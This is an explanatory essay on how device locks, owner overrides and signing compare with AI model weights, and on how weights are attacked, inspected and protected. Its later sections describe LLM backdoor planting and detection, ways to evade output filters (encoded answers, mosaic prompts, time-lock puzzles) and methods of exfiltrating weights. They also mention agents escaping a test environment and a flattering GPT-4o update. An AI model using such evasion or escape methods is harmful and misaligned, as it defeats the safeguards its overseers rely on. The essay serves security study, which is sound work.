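Both sides have overstated their case. Registered apps account for over 99% of Android installs, but Google registers eligible Play apps automatically, so the figure isn't evidence that developers outside Play accept the registration rule. Keep Android Open says there is "no opt-out", but it also lists nine steps for opting out. A petition against the change has more than 318,500 signatures, according to Cybernews' *Google faces backlash over Android lockdown plans*.

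### Intruders the owner can't see

A strict sandbox also limits the programs an owner might use to look for an intruder. A security tool on a PC can list the running programs and read their memory, but an antivirus app on an iPhone is confined like any other app, and the owner has no administrator account. Spyware that escapes its sandbox can therefore access more of the phone than anyone looking for it can.

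Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, called the iPhone's locked-down security "a double-edged sword" in 2021, AppleInsider reported. He thought that it kept out most attackers, but that the top 1% would get in and "the impenetrable fortress of the iPhone protects them". His team at first found no evidence of hacking on an Al Jazeera journalist's phone. The team found the intrusion by routing the phone's traffic through a VPN and noticing connections to servers of NSO Group, which makes the Pegasus spyware.

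NSO also tried to erase traces of its attacks. Beer and Groß (2022), of Google's Project Zero, analyzed one of its iPhone exploits, which arrived as a file with a .gif extension. After gaining a foothold, the exploit tried to find and delete that file, which would have been an investigator's best evidence of how the attacker got in.

Investigators have to rely on what the system records. One useful file was shutdown.log, in which an iPhone lists programs that delay it from switching off. Older versions of Pegasus and Predator, two commercial spyware products, left traces there. When Apple released iOS 26 in September 2025, the phone began to overwrite the file at every restart, so anyone who updated and restarted lost the old evidence, according to iVerify's *Key IOCs for Pegasus and Predator Spyware Cleaned With iOS 26 Update*. Owners had no setting that would have preserved the file. iVerify,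 which sells phone security, didn't know whether the change was a bug or a decision. *With iOS 26.2 Release, Apple Reverses Course on Shutdown.log* (Frielingsdorf, 2026) reports that Apple restored the old behaviour in iOS 26.2, though newer spyware no longer leaves those traces.

The lock is only part of the reason for this. Investigators have often found more traces on iPhones than on Android phones, even though Android is more open. Amnesty International's *Android Intrusion Logging as a new source of data* (2026) explains that Android keeps its most detailed messages in small buffers that fill up quickly, and overwrites old crash reports with new ones. People often ask for help months or years after an attack, when those records are gone. Android's new intrusion logging, which owners have to turn on, stores an encrypted copy of security logs away from the phone, where spyware on the phone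 can't simply delete it. A phone can therefore give its owner better evidence without letting the owner or an intruder change the system.

Marczak's 1% may also be growing. In a CyberWire interview in May 2026, Justin Albrecht of the security company Lookout described Coruna, an iPhone exploit kit that used 23 vulnerabilities and infected phones through websites their owners were likely to visit. The source code of another kit, DarkSword, leaked that spring. Pazukhin and Avraham (2026), in *Three lessons from DarkSword*, call it "government-grade", and a leak like this lets less skilled attackers use tools that only governments could once afford. Most of these attackers would still need victims who haven't installed the latest updates. The lock probably still helps most owners, but a journalist targeted by a government has more reason to want a phone that outsiders can inspect.

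### Signing keys and signed programs

Signature checks on PCs can fail when a private signing key leaks. In the PKFail case, manufacturers shipped devices with test certificates that carried warnings such as "DO NOT TRUST". Someone had posted one of the matching private keys online in 2022, protected by a four-character password. Binarly, a firmware security company, found in 2024 that more than 200 device models relied on that key.

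The loss of keys from MSI, a Taiwanese PC maker, was harder to repair. In 2023 a ransomware group published files stolen from the company, including keys for Intel Boot Guard, which checks a PC's firmware before it runs. The manufacturer fixes the Boot Guard key's fingerprint in the hardware, so neither MSI nor the owners could replace the key on machines already sold. Owners affected by PKFail, which also resulted from someone else's carelessness with a key, could install a new platform key with some effort.

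Phone makers have lost control of signing keys too. In 2022 Google's researchers found malware signed with keys from Samsung, LG and other companies. Those companies used the keys to sign core parts of Android, so an app signed with one could gain system privileges.

Attackers can get past signature checks without a signing key by using a flawed program that already has a valid signature. BlackLotus did this with old Windows bootloaders. In January 2025 the security company ESET described a Microsoft-signed start-up program, included in several system-recovery products, that would load another program without checking its signature. Ransomware gangs use the same method after Windows has started. They install an old driver from a legitimate company and exploit a flaw in it to switch off the victim's security software. Banning a flawed program can break machines that depend on it.

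Most of these attacks work only if the attacker already has administrator rights or physical access, so common malware rarely uses them. They are a serious problem for organisations with determined enemies, but they don't show that boot signing is worthless to everyone else.

### The CrowdStrike outage

Windows has traditionally given security tools much more access than the iPhone has. Many run partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a program can see almost everything on the machine. A tool there can start before most malware, watch other programs and resist attempts to switch it off, but a serious error in it crashes the whole computer.

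On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent its Windows customers a file describing new kinds of attack to look for. CrowdStrike's kernel driver tried to read a twenty-first value from a list of 20, and so read memory outside the list. By Microsoft's estimate, 8.5 million PCs crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Microsoft had certified and signed the driver, but the new file didn't go through that process because it was data for the driver to interpret.

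CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many PCs crashed again during start-up before they could fetch a repair. Staff had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they often also needed a recovery key, which some companies had stored on servers that had crashed too. Customers had been able to delay new versions of CrowdStrike's program but not this kind of file, even though they owned the machines. CrowdStrike later let them decide when to receive such files.

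A Microsoft spokesman said a 2009 agreement with the European Commission prevented the company from closing the kernel to other companies. The agreement required Microsoft to give outside security companies the same access as its own products. Microsoft could also have complied by moving its own products out of the kernel, as long as everyone received equally good replacements for kernel access.

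In June 2025 Microsoft announced a preview of a system that lets security products run outside the kernel, like ordinary programs. Apple had begun a similar change on Macs in 2019. With this design, a faulty update should crash only the security tool and leave the computer running. However, the tool will get only the data that Microsoft's interface provides, and malware that reaches the kernel could evade the tool or turn it off. Security companies will also depend on Microsoft, which sells a competing product, to add new kinds of access when attackers change their methods.

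Symantec and McAfee complained in 2006 when Microsoft stopped other programs from altering the kernel of 64-bit Windows. The restriction hindered their products, but it also blocked the kind of alteration that Sony BMG's rootkit had made. Moving security tools out of the kernel is probably a good trade for most companies if Microsoft's own tools follow the same rules, but an organisation that expects attackers in its kernel has more to lose from the move.

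### What an override costs

Some manufacturers lock a device by default but let the owner unlock it. A Chromebook, a laptop that runs Google's ChromeOS, normally starts only software that Google has signed. The owner can turn on developer mode by holding down a key combination during a restart and confirming the choice on screen. The laptop then erases the owner's local files and stops checking the operating system. Each time it starts after that, it shows a warning screen where the owner can turn the check back on. Schools and companies can block developer mode on the Chromebooks they manage.

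Google's Pixel phones work in a similar way. The owner permits unlocking in the settings, connects the phone to a computer, sends a command and confirms it with the phone's buttons, which a remote attacker can't press. Unlocking erases the phone, so a thief can't use it to read the owner's data. An unlocked phone also shows a warning, which makes it harder to sell an altered phone as an ordinary one. These conditions are close to those Schoen set for his Owner Override, which also depended on the owner's physical presence.

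Unlocking a phone has drawbacks even for a careful owner. While it is unlocked, someone who takes it for an hour may be able to install an altered operating system and return it. A Pixel owner can avoid this by installing another system, such as the security-focused GrapheneOS, and locking the phone again with that system's key. But some banking apps run only if an attestation shows that Google has certified the software, so the owner may lose services even though the phone is no less secure. On many Samsung phones, unlocking permanently disables features such as Samsung's payment service because it makes an irreversible change to the hardware.

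Fraudsters can get around a restriction by persuading the device's owner to override it. Google found that scammers phone people and talk them into switching off Play Protect so that they can install a malicious app. Android now prevents people from switching it off during a call. On Windows, fake "prove you are human" pages tell visitors to paste a command into the system's Run box, where it runs with all the owner's rights.

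Google designed its procedure for unregistered apps with this in mind. An owner must turn on Android's developer options, confirm that nobody is forcing the change, restart the phone and wait 24 hours, as Keep Android Open and *Google Rolling Out Android Sideloading Restrictions Globally In January 2027* describe. The owner can then allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. A scammer who relies on panic can't easily keep a victim frightened for a day, and the delay gives the victim time to ask someone else. Someone who regularly installs unregistered apps can choose the indefinite setting and wait only once.

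Keep Android Open calls the procedure a deterrent, and it surely will deter some people who have good reasons to install an unregistered app. Its stronger objection is that the procedure runs through Google Play Services, which Google can update without releasing a new version of Android. Google could therefore lengthen the wait or remove the option without the owner's consent. Owners can rely on an override only if its maker promises to keep it or, better still, puts it where the maker can't change or remove it.

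## How model weights differ from programs

Locks on phones and PCs control programs, and people often apply arguments about these locks to AI, assuming that a model is just another program. Howard (2023), a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, wrote "Models are just software" in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, where he argued against proposals to license the developers of powerful models. Weights are like programs in that anyone can copy them at almost no cost and they can contain hidden behaviour. But weights and programs differ in ways that affect how well an owner can check and repair them.

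| Property | Ordinary program | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| What happens when someone runs it | The processor carries out its instructions | A separate program reads the numbers and calculates with them |
| What it can do alone | Anything its permissions allow | Nothing |
| What reading it reveals | Much of what it does, if the source code is available | Very little, though statistical tests can give clues |
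| Where hidden behaviour sits | In extra code, which a reviewer may find | In small changes to numbers that already look arbitrary |
| How to repair it | Change the faulty lines | Train the model further, or filter what goes in and comes out |
| What happens to released copies | Nobody can recall them, but most users want the update | Nobody can recall them, and some users prefer the flawed version |
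| Whether perfect screening is possible | No, in general | No, for some models, under cryptographic assumptions |

### Numbers that another program reads

When someone runs a model, the processor follows the instructions of an inference program. That program loads the weights, turns the user's text into numbers, combines those numbers with the weights layer by layer, and turns the result back into text. The weights are numbers, so they can't open a file or send an email. Howard likewise wrote that models "can only calculate numbers" until someone connects them to a system that acts.

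The line between data and programs isn't absolute, though. In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) observed that an interpreter takes in text as data and then executes it as a program, so what a file can do depends on what reads it. He gave the example of a system that can only display files, where no file can change another, whatever it contains. An inference program that only prints text is much like that. If the company in the laptop example connects the same model to a shell, the text can become commands, so a weight file that is harmless on one machine can be dangerous on another.

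### Model files that run code

Some model files contain instructions as well as weights. PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, has traditionally saved them with pickle, Python's general method for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects. One instruction calls a named function, which helps to restore complicated objects but also lets the file's author run a shell command. The command runs while the file is loading, before the model processes any input, and has the permissions of whoever is loading the file.

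In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face whose pickle files gave an attacker remote control of any machine that loaded them. The uploader had compressed the files in an unusual format, and Hugging Face's scanner didn't flag them. The files were also broken partway through, which stopped the scan. Python carries out pickle instructions in order, so the malicious one ran before Python reached the broken part.

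Hugging Face's Safetensors format contains no instructions to run. A Safetensors file has a header that lists the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers, which the loader only has to copy into memory. PyTorch kept the pickle format but restricted it. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, its loader has by default accepted only a short list of approved functions. Users could turn on this restricted mode in earlier versions, but in April 2025 the project disclosed that a malicious file could bypass it in those versions.

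A repository with a safe weight file can still be dangerous. A model with a new design may need code that the standard libraries lack, so its developer includes Python files. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs them only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option, but the instructions for such models usually include turning it on. Loaders can also have flaws. In January 2026, researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, described libraries from Apple, Nvidia and Salesforce that would call a function named in a model's metadata, so loading a file in a supposedly safe format could run code.

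The older argument for owner control applies well to these attacks. A company can refuse pickle files, read any custom code and open unfamiliar models in a sandbox without passwords or network access. It can set all these restrictions itself, without a vendor holding a key.

Checksums and signatures don't show how a model will behave once it is running. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) notes that a matching checksum proves little if an attacker supplied both the file and the checksum.

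### What inspection can find

Programmers write source code in languages that other programmers can read. A reviewer who finds a line that sends passwords to an unknown server knows what it does and can ask why it is there. Training, rather than a programmer, sets a model's weights. A single weight may contribute slightly to millions of different answers without corresponding to any rule that a reviewer could check.

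This weakens the claim that open code is safer because many people inspect it. Nobel and colleagues think the claim holds in part for open-weight models, since anyone can test them for flaws. But people who find a flaw often can't work out its cause, because most developers don't release the training data. For example, users who notice that a model overuses "delve" might guess that its training data contained a lot of formal Nigerian English, where the word is common, but they can't check.

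Mazin Gilbert, who runs the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, is more optimistic. According to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, he said that everyone can see flaws in open models, which also allows people to fix them. But people can't easily see behaviour that appears only after a secret phrase.

Still, people who have the weights can do experiments that a hosted model doesn't allow. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into separate features. Some features detected the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features could stop it.

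Open weights help security research, but mainly through experiments that few users have the skill or time to run, so a million downloads are weak evidence that anyone has run them.

### Planting and finding backdoors

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by slipping documents into its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model had over 40 times as much training data as the smallest. People had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison.

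An attacker can also edit a finished model. Tanveer, who works at Microsoft, made the model Phi-2 output the word "PWNED" in response to a trigger by changing about 5,600 of its 2.78 billion parameters (about 0.0002%). This took 332 seconds. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's first choice for each next token (a word or piece of a word) always matched the original's.

Eight prompts are too few to show that nobody would notice the difference. The backdoor Tanveer planted in GPT-2, a much smaller model, changed its ordinary output far more. He also got models to produce text formatted as a request to use a tool, but didn't test whether an agent would carry it out.

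Tanveer compares his 332 seconds with the two years that an attacker spent gaining the trust of the volunteers behind xz-utils, a compression library used on many Linux systems, before adding a backdoor to it in 2024. He offers the comparison only as an illustration. It exaggerates the difference, because the xz attacker spent most of that time getting the code accepted and distributed, and someone who alters a model still has to persuade people to download it. Detection is a more telling difference. An engineer found the xz backdoor by investigating why logins were taking slightly too long. Changing a few thousand weights doesn't slow a model down or leave any malicious code to find.

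Nobody can find a backdoor's trigger by trying every possible text, because even five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allow more than 10²² combinations. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes tests on 125 language models, about half of them with backdoors, in which some triggers were random sentences of 5 to 20 words. Detectors therefore often start from a suspicious output and search for text that makes the model produce it, then check how reliably that text works when added to ordinary prompts.

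Models tend to memorise some of the poisoned examples they were trained on, so Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner tries to extract these examples, looks for recurring phrases and ranks them as possible triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a good result, but 13 clean models are too few to measure the false-alarm rate precisely. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 about one time in 20.

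The scanner may also do worse if the trigger isn't a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor was triggered by an obsessive way of writing about a fictional world such as Harry Potter's. When the researchers sampled 512 pieces of text from the model to test the scanner's premise, only one was related to the backdoor.

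In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) searched for triggers using a statistic calculated from the weights, without running the suspect model. The statistic identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, so inspecting weights can sometimes reveal a backdoor. When Khilar trained models to suppress the statistic, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, but it still did in some parts of each network.

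Tanveer's scanner shows how hard it is to declare a model clean. He tested it on 22 models, five of which had backdoors. It labelled four of the five "backdoored", and labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious", so a company that rejected every suspicious model would have rejected all the clean ones.

An owner may be able to detect a backdoor when it activates, even without knowing the trigger. Researchers have trained simple probes to recognise from a model's internal activity that it is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites scores above 99% on a standard measure of how well such probes separate bad cases from normal ones, though only for models in which researchers had planted the backdoors themselves. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can use such a probe, but customers of a hosted model have to rely on the provider to do so.

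Backdoor detection also has theoretical limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how a dishonest trainer could use a digital-signature check to hide a backdoor in any model. The backdoor activates only on inputs with a valid signature, which only the trainer can produce. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can detect the backdoor just by querying the model.

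The paper also proves the stronger result that inspectors can't find the backdoor even with access to the weights and training data, but only for certain simpler training methods. Nobody has shown that today's language models can hide a backdoor that well. For now, a scan is most useful against attackers who haven't prepared for it, and it doesn't replace getting the weights from a source the owner trusts.

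### Repair and recall

The bug behind the CrowdStrike outage was easy to locate, and checking the length of one list prevents it without affecting anything else.

Suppose instead that the model behind the company's coding agent sometimes writes code that passes a customer's input to a database without checking it. The model has no faulty line to change. Its developer can train it further on corrected examples, but the training may not carry over to other databases and may make something else worse. The company can also leave the model alone and scan the code it writes for this mistake. Scanning is often quicker, but it catches only mistakes that someone has thought to look for.

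Training can also do damage that is hard to detect. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it for something else, and standard tests often failed to detect this. But according to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, one training method made backdoors easier to remove in the models tested, even though the researchers using it didn't know the trigger.

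Open-source projects can combine the work of many people. Intel and AMD both contribute code to Linux to support their own chips, and the other developers can read each change before accepting it. Nobel and colleagues argue that open-weight models can't work this way, because nobody can confidently predict how a change to the weights will affect the rest of the model. Outsiders also can't rebuild the model without the training data. A company that fine-tunes a model to fix a flaw may have to repeat the work when the developer releases a new version, and for deeper problems it may have to ask the developer for help, much as it would with a proprietary product.

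Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". The same is true of programs. Sony BMG could recall its discs from shops, but it couldn't remove its software from people's PCs. The important difference is who wants the repair. When a flaw in a program exposes its owner to attack, the owner has good reason to install the update, and the old copies gradually disappear. But people who want to exploit a flaw in a model to misuse it will keep the old copy. Updates can therefore protect hosts from flaws in open-weight models, but they do much less to protect third parties from misuse.

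A provider can change a hosted model for everyone at once. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, flatter people excessively, and within days it restored the previous version. Users didn't choose the update or have to do anything to reverse it, but a business that had tested its product with the earlier version might have found the product suddenly behaving differently. A downloaded copy doesn't change unless its owner changes it, but the owner has to find out about flaws and deal with them alone.

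### Why no virus detector is perfect

An owner who can't rely on inspection or repair can't fully rely on screening out whatever is harmful either. Fred Cohen showed in the 1980s that perfect screening is impossible even for programs. He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly altered.

His proof starts by supposing that someone has a perfect detector, D, which correctly classifies any program as a virus or not a virus. Cohen then describes a program, CV, that begins by running D on its own code. If D classifies CV as a virus, CV does nothing, so D has flagged a program that infects nothing. If D classifies CV as not a virus, CV infects another program, so D has missed a virus. D is wrong either way, so there can be no perfect detector.

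Keeping D secret doesn't help, because the proof requires only that a program like CV could exist, even if no attacker could write it. Running the suspect program and watching it doesn't work either. Evans explains why in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, using the example of a program that infects a file only after finishing some other job. That program acts as a virus only if the first job ends, so a perfect virus detector could tell us whether any given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do that in every case.

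These proofs rule out less than they may seem to, because they assume a computer with unlimited memory. Evans points out that a real computer has a finite number of states, so in theory a detector could run a program until a state repeated, though this would take an astronomically long time.

The proofs don't rule out detectors that make mistakes. If D labels CV a virus, that is a false alarm, but CV infects nothing. A detector can avoid missing any virus by rejecting every program it can't confirm is safe, as a list of approved software does.

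Cohen suggested tolerating some false alarms and some misses to catch many viruses. He noted in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) that any particular virus can be detected, but any particular detector can be evaded. Evasion can still limit a virus. For example, a virus has to spread slowly to evade a detector that looks for unusually frequent changes to files.

### Harmless parts and coded answers

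A provider can put a filter in front of a language model to block harmful prompts, or behind it to block harmful answers. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers what such filters could achieve if they judged text by its meaning. Because models read and write programs, a filter of this kind would have to decide whether a program is malicious, and no filter can do that correctly for every program, just as no virus detector can.

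Glukhov and colleagues also gave an argument that doesn't depend on unlimited memory. Suppose a user tells a model to encode its answer in a way that only the user can reverse. Someone who can decode the answer can do as much harm with it as with the original, and any harmless-looking text might be the encoded form of something harmful. If the filter has to block a harmful answer in every encoding, it must block everything or allow everything. The argument assumes that the model can apply any encoding correctly and that the filter has no information about which one the user has chosen. A filter that also reads the prompt might detect the encoding instructions.

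Their other attack, the "mosaic prompt", needs no code. A user divides a harmful task into parts that each look innocent and asks for them in separate conversations. In their example, a user who wants a program that steals what people type asks for a company email telling staff to download an attachment, a function that saves keystrokes to a file, and a function that emails a file. Each has legitimate uses, and a filter that checks only one conversation cannot detect that the user will combine them.

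Even a model that can give only two answers can leak a forbidden text. The user treats one answer as 0 and the other as 1, and asks for the text one bit at a time. This works only if the model follows the instructions exactly and no input filter blocks them.

Mosaic prompts only help users who know which parts to ask for and how to put them together, and someone who already knows that may not need much help. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the danger has to be judged case by case. A filter will probably do more to stop beginners than experts, which is still worthwhile if there are many more beginners.

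### Prompts that no fast filter can recognise

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) used cryptography to prove a different limit. Their main theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a way to generate harmful prompts for it that no filter running much faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones.

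The proof depends on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In the version that Ball and colleagues use, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. The answer is `r^(2^t) mod n`. With r = 2, n = 77 and t = 10, ten squarings give 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can instead divide the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, by 6 × 10 = 60 and use only the remainder. The remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. This shortcut saves little here, but a real puzzle uses a huge n that only its maker can factor and a t large enough that everyone else needs a long time to finish the squarings.

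The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to the puzzle as the key. The encrypted request looks like a string of random bits. An ordinary text generator chooses its words partly at random, so the attacker can use these bits in place of the random choices to produce a prompt that looks innocent. The model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't detect the harmful request.

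The theorem requires that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. It also requires that the filter be much faster than the model, have no access to the model's internals while it is in use, and let most innocent prompts through. Ball and colleagues defend the speed condition by saying that if a company could run a filter as powerful as the model, it would have to work out how to make the filter itself safe.

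Further theorems cover filters that can take longer. Under other common cryptographic assumptions, no practical filter can recognise the harmful prompts if the attacker shares a secret key with the model or uses the model's public key. Another theorem constructs a model and a definition of harm for which even a filter that runs for longer than the model can't recognise harmful answers. Rewriting prompts instead of rejecting them doesn't always help either.

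The weak point in Ball and colleagues' argument is the model in their proof, which they admit is contrived because it is designed to decode hidden messages and obey them. Their theorem shows that some models can't be filtered, but it doesn't show that any model now on sale is one of them. They reply that attacks that once seemed artificial have turned out to be real, such as the 2016 attack in which a thief used a flaw to take more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts. That is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but it doesn't support their broader conclusion that outside filters can't make AI safe, because a filter may still work well on a model that nobody designed to defeat it.

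The theorem applies most directly to a backdoored model. If a company downloads weights from a stranger and puts a low-compute filter in front of them to make them safe, the stranger could, at least in principle, have built in the kind of decoder that the proof describes. A filter can reduce the harm done by a model that its owner basically trusts, but it can't be relied on to make an untrustworthy model safe.

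Other measures can limit the damage without requiring a filter that is always right. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as an ordinary computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring. A provider can close an account after several suspicious requests, so an attacker has fewer chances to find a gap in the filter. A company can also keep text from untrusted sources away from an agent's more dangerous tools. For narrow jobs, it can restrict the model to a list of approved answers, though this makes the model much less useful.

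### Are models general-purpose computers?

Howard argued against licensing mainly on the grounds that models are "general-purpose computing devices". He thought nobody could guarantee that a model will never do harm, just as nobody could build a computer that can't send a blackmail threat. He concluded that governments should regulate how people use models, especially in risky settings such as medicine, rather than who may develop them. He warned that restricting development would leave a few companies with the full models and everyone else with restricted services, and that people who wanted power would try to steal the weights or get jobs where they could use them.

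The comparison between models and general-purpose computers works well for misuse. Doctorow argued that nobody can build a computer that runs every program except the harmful ones, and mosaic prompts show a similar limit for models. A model that can write a function for emailing files can also write it for someone who is stealing them. The comparison also works for models connected to tools. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model with external memory and a way to run code can in principle carry out any computation.

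Evans explains that all computers are basically equivalent, so the processor in a microwave oven could do the work of a supercomputer with enough time and memory. The argument works less well for model weights alone, because models aren't equivalent in this way. A small model won't design a better enzyme than a large one just because it runs for longer, and models still make mistakes in tasks that an ordinary program performs exactly. Withholding a model can therefore deny people an ability that they couldn't get from another model or a faster chip, at least until someone trains a comparable model.

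A model also contains a great deal that its developer put into it through training, possibly including instructions for poisoning someone. An empty computer contains no such instructions, and neither does a pen, another of Howard's comparisons. The developer can leave certain material out of the training data or train the model to refuse certain requests. Neither measure is guaranteed to work, but a processor's maker has no similar choice.

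Howard's distinction between developing a model and using it has become harder to maintain. In 2023 he wrote that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model can't cause harm until someone uses it. This is still true of a model that is only a file on a disk, but developers now give models tools during training and testing. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 had escaped from a test environment, so a rule that covered only finished products in risky settings would not have applied to them.

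Model weights are easy to copy, as Howard says, but that doesn't make them easy to steal. Banks have good reason to protect their customer records, which are also easy to copy. Howard described weights as "just a bunch of numbers" that people could pass around for free once they had them, and he concluded that trying to stop models from spreading was pointless. His conclusion doesn't account for the difficulty of getting the weights in the first place.

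## Restrictions against copying the weights

Nobody can recall weights once they are public, so a developer that wants to keep a model secret has to protect every copy. It can encrypt the copies on disk, but ordinary inference software can't calculate with encrypted numbers, so the unencrypted weights have to be in a machine's memory whenever someone uses the model. How safe they are there depends largely on who holds the machine.

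### From an encrypted file to an answer

Suppose the company in the laptop example wants to run a secret model on its own server, so that its source code never leaves the building. The developer could send an encrypted file and keep the key until the server proves that it is running approved software. Each step can fail:

| Step | What happens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The weights sit on a disk in encrypted form | Someone finds the key, or a second copy that nobody encrypted |
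| Attestation | The server's trusted hardware signs a statement of which software it is running | The approved software has a flaw, or an attacker forges the statement |
| Release of the key | The developer's key server checks the statement and sends the key | The key server approves the wrong software, or is offline |
| Decryption | The trusted hardware turns the file into readable numbers | Someone gets the key or the numbers out of the machine's memory |
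| Inference | The processor calculates with the readable weights | Timing or power use gives away information about them |
| Output | The answer leaves the machine | An attacker hides pieces of the weights in the answers |

The riskiest steps are decryption and inference, when the key and the readable weights are on the same machine. On an ordinary server, an administrator could copy them from memory. Trusted hardware is meant to prevent this by keeping even the operating system from reading that memory, an approach called confidential computing.

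The American research organisation RAND (2024) set three conditions for using trusted hardware to protect weights. The hardware must resist physical attacks. It must create the encryption key internally and never release it. It must also run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's answers. RAND wrote that the trusted hardware in GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic, did not yet protect against physical attacks.

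Even if no one could copy a model's weights, someone could still train another model to imitate its answers. However, such imitations typically perform much worse than the original, according to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026).

### The developer's own data centre

A developer that restricts copying of the weights on its own servers is protecting its own property against theft. Most of the people it restricts are its own staff.

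RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing employees and breaking into the building. It warned that a strong defence against one doesn't make up for a weak defence against another. It described five levels of security. The first should keep out amateurs, the third should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the fifth should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged the fifth level impossible to achieve in 2024.

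At the third level, even authorised staff cannot read the weights directly. They use a narrow interface that someone has checked for ways to copy the model. This check is difficult because even a function that returns one weight at a time lets a program copy them all through repeated calls. RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, at most 50 work with the weights freely on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies.

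Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought weights could be secure only if very few people had access to them, while others considered such a reduction unnecessary or impractical. Popular software for debugging models and studying how they work needs full access to the weights, so using it breaks the third-level rules. The same kind of software helps researchers look for backdoors, so restricting access too tightly could hinder a developer's own inspectors as well as thieves.

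Anthropic described its measures in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published when it released Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Staff computers run only approved programs. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It called these limits preliminary, but said that setting them up had forced it to learn how data was leaving, which helped it detect and respond to attacks. Limits on outgoing data can therefore improve a company's security even before they are tight enough to stop a theft.

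Anthropic's security standard covered corporate espionage teams but excluded both states that specifically target the company and insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that the standard must therefore cover any such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and that Anthropic probably does not meet it.

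The argument matters because AI developers often rent their servers from cloud companies, whose staff can physically reach the machines. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, but a contract can't physically prevent access. A developer that rents servers is partly in the position of a customer relying on someone else's hardware, so it has its own reasons to want trusted hardware.

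### How long a theft takes

Weights are large, so copying them out takes time, which gives a defender time to respond. One terabyte takes about 2.2 hours to send at 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that a limit on outgoing traffic works no matter how the attacker got in, because nobody can steal 10 gigabytes from a data centre that lets out less than that.

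The limit has to apply to the data centre as a whole. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server could send 1 megabit per second, the attacker could copy a full terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes.

A thief can also compress the weights before copying them out. Compression for everyday use must leave a model that runs quickly, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters about 16-fold, then trained it on 1 billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the amount used in its original training. Its score on a standard test of knowledge fell by only 1.6%. A model with random weights given the same training did no better than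 guessing, so the repaired model's knowledge came from the compressed weights.

At 1 megabit per second, 16-fold compression cuts the time needed to copy the weights from 93 days to about six. If defenders have a 5% chance of detecting the theft each day, this raises the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed from less than 1% to about 74%.

Brown and colleagues also suggest that 100-fold compression may be possible, but the evidence is weaker. Their main evidence is that a 70-billion-parameter model's compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals, but they did not show that the repaired model still worked well. They also compressed a 7-billion-parameter model about tenfold and repaired it with much less training. It scored 48.5 on the knowledge test, where guessing would give about 25.

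If the defender inspects all outgoing traffic, the thief may have to hide the weights in ordinary answers sent to accounts it controls. The number of days this takes is

`T = M / (c × E × N × s)`

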